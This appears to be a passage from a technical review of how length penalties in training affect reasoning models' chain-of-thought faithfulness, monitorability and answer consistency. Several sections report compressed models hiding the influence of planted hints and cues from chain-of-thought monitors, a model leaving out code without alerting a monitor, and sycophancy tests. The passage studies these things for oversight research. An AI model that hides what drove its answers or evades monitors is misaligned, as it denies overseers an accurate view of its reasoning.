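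The keyword count and the judge's count differ on chains where the model mentions the professor but claims to ignore him. Suppose a model switches to the hinted answer 100 times. Before the penalty, it admits relying on the professor in 20 chains, and in another 40 it mentions him but says it will reason independently. After the penalty, those numbers are 30 and 15. The keyword count includes both groups and falls from 60 to 45, while the judge's count includes only the first and rises from 20 to 30, even though both are based on the same texts.

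Brevity probably affects the two kinds of mention differently. A long chain of reasoning restates the question and considers every part of it, so it often names the professor in passing. Those passing mentions are easier to cut than a sentence that settles the answer.

The researchers also reproduced the decline when they used keywords on the same models. Their results fell within the original 95% confidence interval for all but one checkpoint. To get that close, they had to change the hint's position, because acknowledgement rates differed considerably between hints at the start, middle and end of the prompt. The disagreement therefore comes almost entirely from the definition of an acknowledgement, though hint placement also affects the acknowledgement rates.

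Which definition is better depends on what the overseer wants to know. Any mention helps an overseer who only wants to know that a prompt contains something suspicious. But if the question is why the model chose A, a chain that mentions the professor, promises to ignore him and then picks his answer is misleading. The judge's count is therefore the better measure of faithfulness, though it still shows only the cause stated in the text.

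Faithfulness also rose in the models the researchers trained themselves. On Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, it increased with penalty strength and with the number of training steps. Across all the models, it rose roughly in proportion to compression. The researchers measured compression on MATH-500, not on the hinted questions.

If shorter chains were already more faithful, the penalty could have raised faithfulness just by making them more common. To test this, the researchers took the original Qwen3-4B's faithfulness at each chain length and applied it to the lengths the trained model produced. Suppose the original model is faithful in 40% of short chains and 20% of long ones, and writes equal numbers of each, for an average of 30%. If the trained model writes 90% short chains, the change in length alone predicts 38%. If the trained model actually reaches 50%, length explains 8 of the 20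 points and leaves 12 unexplained. In the real data, length left about 59% of the increase unexplained at the strongest penalty.

The researchers could not explain the remainder. They measured backtracking as the number of times per token that the model wrote "wait". Among chains of equal length, those with more backtracking were more often faithful, yet the penalty reduced backtracking overall. They guess that a model sometimes goes back and forth between the correct answer and the hinted one until it breaks the tie by citing the hint.

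They also found that faithfulness peaked at about the same chain length in every version of Qwen3-4B and was lower for shorter or longer chains. More compression could make most chains shorter than that length, so the upward trend may not continue.

In a follow-up test, the researchers showed the model its earlier chain of thought and asked whether the hint had been a significant input. They also asked the reverse, whether it could confirm that it had not relied on the hint, so that a model that always answered yes would score only half. When the earlier chain had mentioned the hint, the penalised model admitted using it more often than the original model did. This held even when both models read the same chain, written by the original model.

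NeuronFeed, a news site, describes an experiment with contrary results. Compressed chains mentioned misleading hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often, though the hints influenced answers almost as much as before. A monitor's detection rate fell from 69% to 49% on Qwen3-14B and from 60% to 48% on a 4B model. The account is second-hand, but the fall in mentions fits the keyword results, and the fall in detection suggests that losing these mentions can make monitoring less effective.

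### Predicting answers from the reasoning

Hint tests work only if models follow bad hints, and better models follow them less often. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no hint, based on the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will answer related questions.

A model first decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the answer and the description of a similar patient, and guesses what the first model will say about that patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The similar patients are real records from the same dataset that differ in at most two features. If $a_0$ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and $a_1$ its accuracy with it, the score is:

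$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

The denominator is the room for improvement. A score of 1 means the explanation made every guess correct, 0 means it was no help, and a negative score means it misled the predictor.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on seven datasets and found gains of 11% to 37%. They reached the same conclusion using chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users. But between 5% and 15% of explanations led every predictor to guess wrong. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight into four men or swerve into four women. GPT-5.2 let it continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were reversed, it swerved into the men.

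Lewis-Lim and colleagues used this measure to compare three penalties on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B-Think. The penalties were a hard limit of 3,000 or 4,000 tokens, the Kimi rule based on position within the group, and the L1 rule with a target in the prompt. They trained on 2,223 competition maths problems and tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, which gives 15 settings in all. The table shows the normalised gain, followed by the consistency, which is the share of repeated samples on one question that give the model's most common answer.

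| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 29.8%, 90.9% | 32.7%, 89.1% | 38.4%, 91.9% |
| Hard limit | 29.6%, 91.3% | 29.0%, 87.9% | 38.5%, 91.5% |
| Kimi rule | 33.1%, 90.9% | 23.0%, 84.9% | 29.7%, 88.8% |
| L1, target 512 | 30.6%, 89.4% | 24.6%, 88.0% | 21.5%, 84.7% |
| L1, target 1,000 | 26.4%, 89.3% | 24.3%, 87.1% | 21.3%, 84.4% |
| L1, target 3,000 | 25.3%, 87.8% | 26.4%, 86.2% | 20.3%, 83.2% |

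The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The exceptions include some models whose chains of thought were heavily shortened. For example, on Qwen3-8B, the Kimi rule cut the chain of thought by 65% and the gain rose by 3.3 points.

### Why less consistent answers count as less faithful

A model's inconsistency limits how much its explanations can help an observer predict its answers. If the model answers yes in six samples out of ten, an observer with a perfect explanation can still correctly predict its answer at most 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues estimated this limit by sampling ten answers to each related question and scoring an ideal predictor that always guesses the most common one.

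On Qwen3-4B, the Kimi rule lowered the ceiling from 64.0% to 49.2%. The original model's gain of 32.7% was about half its ceiling. If the chains had stayed equally informative, predictors would have achieved the same share of the lower ceiling, and the gain would have fallen by 7.6 points. It fell by about 9.6, so the lower ceiling accounts for roughly 80% of the loss.

In the 11 settings where the gain fell, consistency fell by 1 to 9 points. The lower ceiling explained more than half of this loss in eight of them. For Qwen3-4B with L1 targets of 512 and 1,000, it explained only about a quarter, so most of the loss there came from less informative reasoning. Across all 15 settings, changes in consistency had a correlation of 0.87 with changes in the gain, compared with 0.46 for changes in length.

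The diabetes dataset shows how a chain of thought can become less useful to an observer without changing much. The task is to predict from a short description whether a patient has diabetes. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for 99% of the others, and its chains of thought named glucose as the deciding factor. An observer who read one chain could predict nearly all of the model's other answers.

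After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, the model answered yes in 91% of samples for patients with diabetic glucose, about half for those with prediabetic glucose, and a quarter for those with normal glucose. An observer who knows only the glucose level can now predict the answers for prediabetic patients no better than chance. Consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5% and the normalised gain from 76.7% to 11.8%. The chains still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, which may have been correct, but the model's answers no longer followed that factor reliably.

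Whether this counts as unfaithfulness depends partly on the definition, since a chain of thought could accurately describe what happened in one sample and still be a poor guide to the next. Either way, the chain is less useful to someone who wants to know how the model will treat other patients, and asking for more detailed reasoning would not fix that.

The chains were already weak in the cases that matter most. In one Olmo3-7B example, two patients with prediabetic glucose differ only in genetic risk. The original model answered no for the low-risk patient and yes for the medium-risk one. Its chain for the first patient dismissed genetic risk and gave glucose as the deciding factor, so all three predictors who read it guessed no for the second patient. Without the chain, all three had correctly guessed yes.

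That pattern holds generally. When the small change in the input changed the model's answer, the original models' chains lowered the predictors' accuracy by 2 to 3 points. After training, the chains lowered it by another 3 to 8 points in 10 of the 15 settings. The overall gain must therefore come from cases where the answer stays the same.

Some tasks showed the opposite effect. On a bank marketing dataset, L1 training raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to between 83% and 85%, and the gain rose by around 20 points. A model can become more consistent by adopting a cruder rule, so its decisions may not have improved.

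It is hard to attribute all of the loss to the penalties, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues compared each model with its original version, not with one given the same training without a penalty. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025), which they cite, found that reinforcement learning on outcomes alone also changes faithfulness, which rises at first and then levels off.

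The largest losses also came from models that training had damaged more broadly. With L1 training, Olmo3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 92% to between 67% and 71%. It also barely learned to follow the length target, averaging 1,231 tokens per chain on MATH-500 for a target of 512 and only 1,422 for a target of 3,000. General damage can't explain all of the losses, though, because the Kimi rule left Qwen3-4B's MATH-500 accuracy intact and still reduced the gain by nearly 10 points.

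### Detecting an outside influence

Monitorability is how well an observer who reads only the chain of thought can detect a given property of the model's behaviour. Here the property is whether a planted cue influenced the answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues use a measure from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The measure accounts for the possibility that a model would have given the cued answer without the cue.

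Suppose a model gives the cued answer 60% of the time with the cue and 30% without it. The cue then accounts for at least half of the cued answers, so a useful monitor should flag at least half of them. If it flags 40%, its detection score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The measure multiplies this by the geometric mean of two rates at which the monitor correctly leaves other answers unflagged, one with the cue present and one without. If both rates are 0.9, the final score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

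The simpler hint test does not correct for chance switches. A model sometimes switches to the hinted answer only because of random sampling, and in those cases its reasoning text can be accurate without mentioning the hint. If training makes answers less consistent, chance switches will become more common and faithfulness will appear to fall.

One set of cues tested sycophancy, the tendency to adjust an answer to suit the user. The model gave advice after the prompt or a tool's output revealed the user's views. No model's score fell by more than 0.08 after training, even with chains of thought up to 70% shorter. The shortest chains still tended to start with a summary of the user's profile and relate the answer to it.

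The other cues were sentences added to 150 medical exam questions, saying that most colleagues, or most doctors, favour a wrong option. The score fell by 0.1 or less for most trained models, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lowered it by more than 0.2 on all three models, including from 0.87 to 0.62 on Qwen3-4B.

The drop in score correlated with how much the chains had shortened relative to the original model's (0.68) more closely than with their absolute length, which predicted it poorly. For example, Olmo3-7B with the 512-token target wrote longer chains than Qwen3-8B with the hard limit, but scored 0.49 against 0.83.

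Compression made a cue's influence harder to see in the reasoning text. On Qwen3-8B, the share of cued answers whose chain did not mention the cue rose from 6% to 40% under the 512-token target. One question describes a teenager with rigid muscles and a high fever after surgery, and includes a note that doctors most often choose cyproheptadine, the wrong answer. The original model chose that drug and gave the note as its reason. The compressed model also chose it, but gave clinical reasons instead.

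In 37% of cued answers, up from 11%, Qwen3-4B's reasoning mentioned the cue but presented it as confirming a conclusion already reached. The scoring counts these as undetected influence. A keyword search would have counted them all as acknowledgements and missed the change.

The medical cues also became more persuasive on some models. Under the 512-token target, the claim about colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's chance of giving the cued answer by 31 points, compared with 21 points for the original model. On Olmo3-7B, the Kimi rule increased the effect of the claim about doctors from 25 points to 39. The few notable changes in sycophancy were decreases.

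### Where the disagreements come from

Definitions matter most clearly in the dispute over hints, where keywords and a judge gave opposite trends on the same trained models. Definitions can't explain everything, because the medical monitor also required the cue to meaningfully influence the answer, and it recorded a decline.

Whether a model discloses a cue also depends on the task. The same trained models hid medical cues but disclosed a user's political views, probably because advice for a particular person naturally begins with that person, so mentioning the cue takes one sentence and is part of the task. A medical question contains plenty of clinical detail that a model can use to build a different justification.

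The effect of compression is easiest to see in the L1 models, because the trained weights are the same for all three length targets and only the number in the prompt changes. On Qwen3-4B, monitorability for medical cues was close to the original model's at 3,000 tokens and fell as the target shrank, so the shorter reasoning itself caused the drop. Normalised gain, however, was 6 to 8 points below the original at all three targets, including the one where the chains were nearly as long as before. That loss came from how training changed the model's answers, and a user could not undo it by asking for more reasoning.

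The amount of compression alone doesn't explain why the hint results differ from the medical ones. The two researchers' shortest outputs were about 15% of the original length, and the Kimi rule shortened Qwen3-4B's chains on MATH-500 to 16% of their original length. Models acknowledged hints more often in the first case, while most comparable models in the second lost a little monitorability on medical cues. The cues, the scoring and the training rules all differed, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

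Lewis-Lim and colleagues describe two other studies that add to the mixed evidence. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this on toy tasks by penalising reasoning above a fixed length. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalised the number of words and found no consistent effect. Some of their models also learned to satisfy the word counter without really reasoning less, so a drop in measured length may not mean that a model is reasoning less.

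All the penalised models in the two main studies have 8 billion parameters or fewer, and the monitoring tests involve single questions or short exchanges. Lewis-Lim and colleagues considered using SHADE-Arena, which gives an agent a hidden task alongside its official one, but in preliminary trials even 32B models could not complete the tasks reliably enough to test. The closest evidence on longer tasks comes from the refactoring experiment, where the model left out code and its chain of thought contained nothing to alert the monitor.

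## Variation between samples from the same model

A model that gets half its answers right may always answer the same half of the questions correctly and always miss the rest, or it may answer each question correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. Its accuracy is 50% either way, but its mistakes are consistent in the first case and inconsistent in the second. Classical regularisation adds some consistent error to remove a larger amount of inconsistent error. A length penalty might do the same for repeated samples from one model. Testing this requires measuring the two kinds of error separately.

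### Splitting error into bias and variance

Take a question with three options, of which A is correct. Write each answer as three numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others, so the correct answer $y$ is (1, 0, 0). If $f_i$ is the answer in sample $i$ and $\bar f$ is the average of all $N$ samples, the average squared error splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert f_i - y\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert \bar f - y\rVert^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \lVert f_i - \bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

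Squared bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one. Variance measures how far the model's individual answers are from that average.

Suppose the correct answer is A, and in ten samples the model answers A five times, B three times and C twice. If we write A as (1, 0, 0), B as (0, 1, 0) and C as (0, 0, 1), a correct answer has a squared error of 0. A wrong one has a squared error of 2, because two of its three numbers are off by 1, so the average over the ten samples is 1.00. The average answer is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), so the squared bias is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, and the remaining 0.62 is variance. A model that always answers B has a squared error of 2.00, all of it bias.

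*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the term error-incoherence for the share of error that comes from variance. For a set of questions, this is the total variance across the questions divided by the total error.

| Answers in ten samples (A is correct) | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A five times, B three, C two | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 62% |
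| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |
| B nine times, A once | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |

The last two rows have the same variance, but error-incoherence is 90% for the model that is nearly always right and 10% for the one that is nearly always wrong. When a model gives only the correct answer and one wrong answer to a question, its error-incoherence on that question equals its accuracy, so error-incoherence can rise because the model has improved. Mode leakage, the average share of samples that differ from the model's most common answer, doesn't depend on which answer is correct and is 10% in both rows.

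Textbooks take the average in this formula over models retrained with different seeds or data. Hägele and colleagues instead average over samples from one trained model, so they measure only the variance between those samples.

### Longer reasoning and less predictable mistakes

Hägele and colleagues asked whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They tested three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and the open Qwen3 family. The tasks were the multiple-choice question sets GPQA and MMLU, questions about a model's attitude to things like being disconnected, and SWE-bench, where a model fixes bugs in real software through a series of actions. For SWE-bench, they used a list of unit tests, each marked as passed or failed, in place of the answer options.

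The measurements use at least 30 samples per question. For GPQA and MMLU, the prompts contained ten different sets of worked examples, with three samples per set, so part of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt. The main results use the KL-divergence version of the split, and the squared-error version gave similar patterns.

When they sorted questions by the average length of the model's reasoning, error-incoherence rose with length on every task. Difficulty could explain this, since models write more on hard questions and also get more of them wrong. To control for difficulty, they split each question's samples at their median length. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split runs by number of actions.

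For single-choice answers, squared error depends only on how often the model is right, so the two halves, which had similar accuracy, also had similar total error. Variance made up more of that error in the longer half, so bias made up less. This means the longer samples varied more, but their average was closer to the correct answer.

None of this shows that training with a length penalty would reduce variance. Comparing samples on the same question removes differences between questions, but the samples still differ in ways that affect both length and outcome. For example, one sample may find a clean solution in 500 tokens, while another makes an early mistake, runs into a contradiction, tries two more approaches and settles on one at 4,000 tokens. The mistake made the output longer and the answer unpredictable. A penalty that stopped the second sample at 1,000 tokens would not prevent the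 mistake, and would cut off the attempts to correct it.

Hägele and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they deliberately raised the reasoning budget, a provider setting that lets a model reason for longer. Accuracy improved, and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This effect was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short samples. The researchers suggest that a larger budget leaves more room for backtracking and correcting errors, but the providers haven't published how the setting works.

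The link between length and accuracy should be interpreted with the same caution. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, took ten samples per maths question from each of two 1.5B reasoning models and ranked each question's samples by length. On the MATH problems, the DeepSeek model was most accurate on its second-shortest sample and DeepScaleR on its shortest. For more than 60% of questions, the shortest sample was correct. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found more errors among longer responses across six benchmarks, especially above 10,000 tokens.

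Su and colleagues stopped every output at 8,000 tokens, though, and wrong answers to the MATH problems averaged more than 6,000. Many of these must have reached or come close to the limit, so unfinished answers probably account for part of the decline at long lengths. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) distinguishes extra text that only wastes tokens from extra text that does harm, as when a model reaches the correct answer and then switches to a wrong one. Removing the harmful text would improve both consistency and accuracy, while removing the wasteful text would leave consistency unchanged. A length penalty penalises both kinds equally.

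### Making one model think for longer

In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) made models reason for longer by replacing the marker that ends the chain of thought with "Wait" each time a model produced it. On GSM8K, the 1.5B DeepSeek model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its reasoning grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000.

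Their explanation uses a simplified model in which answers lie on a number line. The model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma_\pi$, and the reward is another bell curve centred on the correct answer, with width $\sigma_r$. If $d$ is the distance between the two centres, the expected reward is:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2s^2}\right), \qquad s^2 = \sigma_r^2 + \sigma_\pi^2$$

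With $\sigma_r$ = 1 and $d$ = 2, the expected reward is 0.054 if the model always gives the same answer. It rises to 0.121 when the variance of the answers is 3, because some of them are close to the correct one, then falls to 0.088 when the variance is 15. If the centre of the answers is within $\sigma_r$ of the correct one, any extra spread lowers the expected reward.

Ghosal and colleagues conclude that the early gains from longer thinking are largely an illusion, produced by more varied outputs rather than better reasoning. They report that the entropy of the 1.5B model's final answers rose with every added "Wait". On MATH-500, entropy rose from 0.02 at 2,657 tokens to 0.12 at 4,983, while accuracy rose by 1.5 points. By 16,109 tokens, entropy had reached 3.0 and accuracy had fallen to 78.3%, below its original 83.2%. If they used natural logarithms, an entropy of 3.0 is equivalent to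 choosing at random among about 20 answers.

The entropy figures show that the model became undecided about its final answer after a given chain of thought, but they don't measure how much separate chains disagree. The intervention also differs from a length penalty, which removes text from before the point where the model would have stopped. The intervention adds text after that point, in a form that was rare in the model's training. Such extra text can be harmful even if everything before it was useful.

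### Matched models at different penalty strengths

A more direct test is to train separate models with the same data and settings, varying only the length control. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026) did this in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, training three small models on competition maths and one of them also on code. Within each setting, all models trained for the same number of steps.

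For maths on the 1.5B DeepSeek model, they tried Arora and Zanette's sigmoid rule, the ALP rule that scales the penalty by solve rate, and DRPO, which gives short correct answers more weight without discouraging long correct ones. For code, and for maths on Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-Base, they used only ALP. They compared these with training that had no length penalty but capped outputs at 16,000 tokens. They also tried GFPO, which in their version trained only on the shortest eight of every 16 rollouts, but outputs grew longer. They guess that discarding long rollouts also discards the long wrong ones, so the model never learns to avoid them.

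Accuracy often peaked at an intermediate output length. The clearest case is Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2024, where the best penalised model scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens and the unpenalised one scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. The DeepSeek model's accuracy also peaked this way on all four maths benchmarks under each of the three rules, and on the code benchmarks under ALP. Penalties that shortened outputs past the peak reduced accuracy. The drop remained when Nohara and colleagues compared models at equal computing time, which gave the models with short outputs more training steps.

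The pattern has exceptions. For Qwen3-1.7B, the unpenalised model matched or slightly beat the best penalised one. On AIME 2025, accuracy rose with length throughout the range for both Qwen3 models, from 27.4% to 35.6% for the 1.7B model and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the 4B model. Nohara and colleagues suggest that AIME 2025 is the hardest of their benchmarks, so outputs never got long enough for accuracy to fall. Difficulty is a weak explanation for the 4B model, though, because without a penalty it scored only 19.5% on AIME 2024, lower than its highest score of 21.5% on AIME 2025.

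To see why accuracy fell at long lengths, Nohara and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each AIME and AMC problem and 16 to each of the others, and grouped identical answers. Mode accuracy, the share of questions on which the most common answer is correct, kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or begun to fall. The models with the longest outputs had a correct most common answer on the most problems, but they gave that answer less reliably.

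For example, suppose the most common answer from a model with long outputs is correct on eight questions out of ten. The model answers correctly in 70% of samples on those eight questions and 10% on the other two. Its accuracy is 58% and its mode accuracy is 80%. The most common answer from a model with shorter outputs is correct on only seven questions, but that model answers correctly in 85% of samples on those seven and 5% on the other three. Its accuracy is 61%, higher than the first model's, even though its mode accuracy is only 70%.

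In three of the four settings that Nohara and colleagues show in their main comparison, mode leakage was lowest near the output length with the best accuracy and higher for shorter and longer outputs. Answers from very short outputs were scattered because the model had not settled on one, and the most common answer was often wrong. Answers from very long outputs were also scattered, but the most common one was usually right. In the fourth setting, Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500, leakage rose steadily with length.

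This is the best evidence that a length penalty can act like a classical regulariser on variance between samples. In the settings with a peak, a moderate penalty makes samples agree more but also makes the model's most common answer wrong on a few more questions. Accuracy rises because the effect of greater agreement is larger. In the U-shaped settings, a penalty strong enough to push lengths well below the peak makes samples agree less and makes the most common answer wrong more often. Increasing weight decay, by contrast, normally continues to lower variance.

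The result also limits the claim that gains from longer thinking are an illusion. Ghosal and colleagues hold the centre of the answer distribution fixed and change only its spread. But across separately trained models, the centre also moved towards the correct answer, which a wider spread alone would not cause.

Some of the scatter at long lengths may come from outputs that get stuck in a loop and never finish. Nohara and colleagues tested whether long outputs were failing because they overran the 32,000-token limit used in testing. When they raised the limit to 64,000, the drop in accuracy remained, and most outputs that overran the first limit also overran the second. They take this as evidence that truncation isn't the main problem. But an output that runs past 64,000 tokens on a school competition problem may well be looping, like those that Zhang and colleagues found in small models,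 and doubling the limit would not help it. If so, the penalty works partly by helping the model finish, and larger models that rarely loop would gain less from it.

### What majority voting recovers

Majority voting means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. As the number of samples grows, its accuracy approaches mode accuracy. In the example with five As, three Bs and two Cs, a large vote always returns A, the correct answer, and the error falls from 1.00 to 0. If the counts for A and B were swapped, a large vote would always return B, and the error would rise from 1.40 to 2.00. A large vote therefore removes the variance by always returning the model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong.

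Majority votes over a few samples recover only part of the difference. If a model gives the correct answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time, a majority vote over nine samples is correct 73% of the time. If the model is correct only 40% of the time, the vote is correct 27% of the time.

Hägele and colleagues tested a related method on o4-mini, averaging the probabilities it gave each option over groups of up to 32 samples. Variance was inversely proportional to group size and bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. Ghosal and colleagues compared voting with forced thinking (repeated "Wait") at a budget of 16,000 tokens per GSM8K question. Relative to one ordinary answer from the 1.5B model, forced thinking lowered accuracy by 11.8% and voting raised it by 10.1%.

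The best penalty strength therefore depends on how people will use the model. The model at the accuracy peak is the best choice for someone who takes a single answer, but someone who can draw 64 samples may do better with a model that writes longer responses, because its most common answer is right more often. The choice is less clear at a fixed token budget, since the 4B model at 6,600 tokens can produce almost two samples for every 12,000-token sample. Nohara and colleagues did not compare models at equal total tokens.

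Voting also needs answers that can match. For code, Nohara and colleagues counted two programs as the same answer if they gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. Essays and medical consultations have no obvious equivalent. Voting over whole sequences of actions is even harder, because an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email can't try again. In those uses, it is more valuable to reduce how much a single sample can vary, and a penalty might help if it has the same effect there as on maths.

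### Why consistency can fall on other tasks

A length penalty may not have the same effect on consistency in every setting. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that, on tasks unlike the maths in training, consistency fell in most settings after training with a length penalty. It rose in some, such as Qwen3-8B on breast cancer recurrence, where it went from 84.2% to between 90% and 95%.

The findings may differ because the studies use different baselines. Nohara and colleagues compare penalised models with one that had the same reinforcement learning but no penalty, whereas Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare them with the model before training. Both findings could be true if training with a penalty increases variation, but by less than training without one.

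The tasks also differ in what training rewards. Rewarding correct answers to maths problems makes those answers more likely, and a penalty that removes loops and repeated reconsideration can strengthen the effect. The training doesn't reward consistent judgements about whether a patient with an intermediate glucose level has diabetes. Such a case is close to the boundary between yes and no, so a small change in how the model weighs the evidence can turn a consistent answer into a nearly even split between the two. These questions also need little reasoning, so the penalty has fewer excessively long outputs to remove.

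Another possible explanation, based on the U-shape, is that heavy compression pushes models past the best length, into the range where short outputs are scattered. This can't explain everything, because Qwen3-4B also became less consistent with the 3,000-token target, which barely shortened its chains.

Testing Nohara and colleagues' matched models on the patient records would help to answer the question. If the unpenalised models also lost consistency there, the baseline would be the main explanation. If only the penalised models did, the benefit seen on maths would be specific to the kind of task used in training with the penalty.

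### Variation between training runs

A classical regulariser reduces differences between models trained separately, but there is almost no evidence on whether a length penalty does the same. No published study seems to have repeated training with a length penalty over several seeds and reported how much the models differ in accuracy or in the answers they favour.

Such a study would measure the variance between training runs. In the earlier example of five separately trained models, where three always answer 12 and two always answer 15, the variance is 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48, and all of it is between runs. Sampling any one of the models a thousand times would not reveal this variance, and neither would taking a majority vote of those samples.

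Some studies have repeated reinforcement learning runs for other purposes, and average accuracy usually varied little. *Semantic-Space Exploration and Exploitation in RLVR for LLM Reasoning* (2025) ran ordinary GRPO with five seeds on a 3B model and reported a standard deviation of 0.72 points in average accuracy. *SD-Search* (2026), also with five seeds and a 3B model, reported 0.8 points for two reinforcement learning methods and 0.7 for a model trained to imitate examples. Scores on single benchmarks can vary more. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), two runs with different seeds differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except GPQA, where they differed by 4.0.

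Behaviour may vary more than accuracy does. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained 32B models to write code, with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation was at most about half a point for accuracy, but up to 3.3 points for the rate at which programs failed by exceeding their resource limits. A single penalised model's accuracy may therefore be fairly representative of its training recipe, but its behaviour less so.

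Penalised training may also be less repeatable than these figures suggest, because runs sometimes collapse, as one of Lee and colleagues' two runs at the same setting did. Nohara and colleagues had an ALP run fail partway through, restarted it with the same settings, and reported the second run, which finished normally. They attribute the failure to a temporary mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software that updates the model. Their runs without a penalty had also been unstable at lower numerical precision, so the penalty may not be the cause. Still, the same penalised recipe both succeeded and failed in each of these two cases, which counts against the idea that a penalty makes training more reproducible.

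The accuracy peak comes from one completed run per setting. With 64 samples on each of 30 problems, sampling noise in an AIME score is below 1 point, so the 5.2-point gap between 24.7% and 19.5% is a real difference between those two models. It is less certain that the training recipes caused the gap, particularly because 24.7% is the best of several penalised runs. Similar peaks under other rules and on other tasks make chance a less likely explanation, but results on different benchmarks often come from the same trained models, so they are not independent.

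## Whether the penalty narrows the set of solutions

Repeated samples can reach the same answer by different methods. Suppose a model is asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One sample adds them one at a time, another pairs 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, and a third uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. All three give 5,050, so consistency is 100% despite the three methods. Conversely, a model that always adds one number at a time could give several different answers if it makes arithmetic errors. Mode leakage measures disagreement between final answers, so a fall in leakage under a moderate penalty doesn't show whether the model uses fewer methods.

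The range of methods a model uses matters when its usual one fails. Someone who can check answers, for instance by running tests on a program, needs only one good attempt out of many. Later training also depends on variety, because it can reinforce only methods the model still uses.

### The best mix of correct outputs

Without a length penalty, every correct output scores 1. A model that always uses the formula has the same expected reward as one that always adds one number at a time, and so does a model that mixes the two in any proportion. The reward therefore favours neither method, and how often the model uses each depends on the starting model and on chance during training.

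A reward that falls with every extra token favours shorter correct responses over longer ones. Under Arora and Zanette's idealised assumptions, the best model then always gives the shortest correct response. This holds at any penalty strength they allow, because moving probability from a correct 2,000-token solution to a correct 500-token one always raises the expected reward. The strength affects how hard training pushes the model towards the shortest correct response.

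A hard limit of 4,000 tokens excludes only solutions longer than that, so every mix of the 500- and 2,000-token solutions is still optimal.

### Two methods under a KL penalty

A KL penalty, which holds the model near its starting point, makes the result less extreme. Let $q(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ under the starting model, $\pi(y)$ its probability under the trained model, and $\tau$ the weight on the KL penalty. Training then maximises:

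$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)] - \tau\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)$$

The best model multiplies each starting probability by an exponential factor, then rescales:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{q(y)\,e^{R(y)/\tau}}{Z}$$

$Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Written in terms of $\pi^*$, the objective is $\tau \log Z - \tau\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

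If the reward is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, training with a KL penalty in theory multiplies the probability of every correct output by the same factor. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) derive this result in *The Invisible Leash* and point out that the relative probabilities of correct outputs therefore stay the same. In theory, then, the model is right more often without using a narrower range of methods.

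A length penalty gives shorter outputs a larger factor. Suppose the starting model uses a correct 500-token method with probability 0.1 and a correct 2,000-token method with probability 0.4, and is wrong the rest of the time. The short method then makes up 20% of correct outputs. If the penalty leaves the short method with a reward higher by $\Delta$, the ratio between the two becomes:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{short})}{\pi^*(\text{long})} = \frac{0.1}{0.4}\,e^{\Delta/\tau}$$

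The table uses a KL weight of 0.1 and a fixed cost per token. The last column is the exponential of the mix's entropy, which is 2 if the model uses both methods equally and 1 if it uses only one.

| Cost per thousand tokens | Reward gap | Short method's share of correct outputs | Effective number of methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 1.57 |
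| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.06 |

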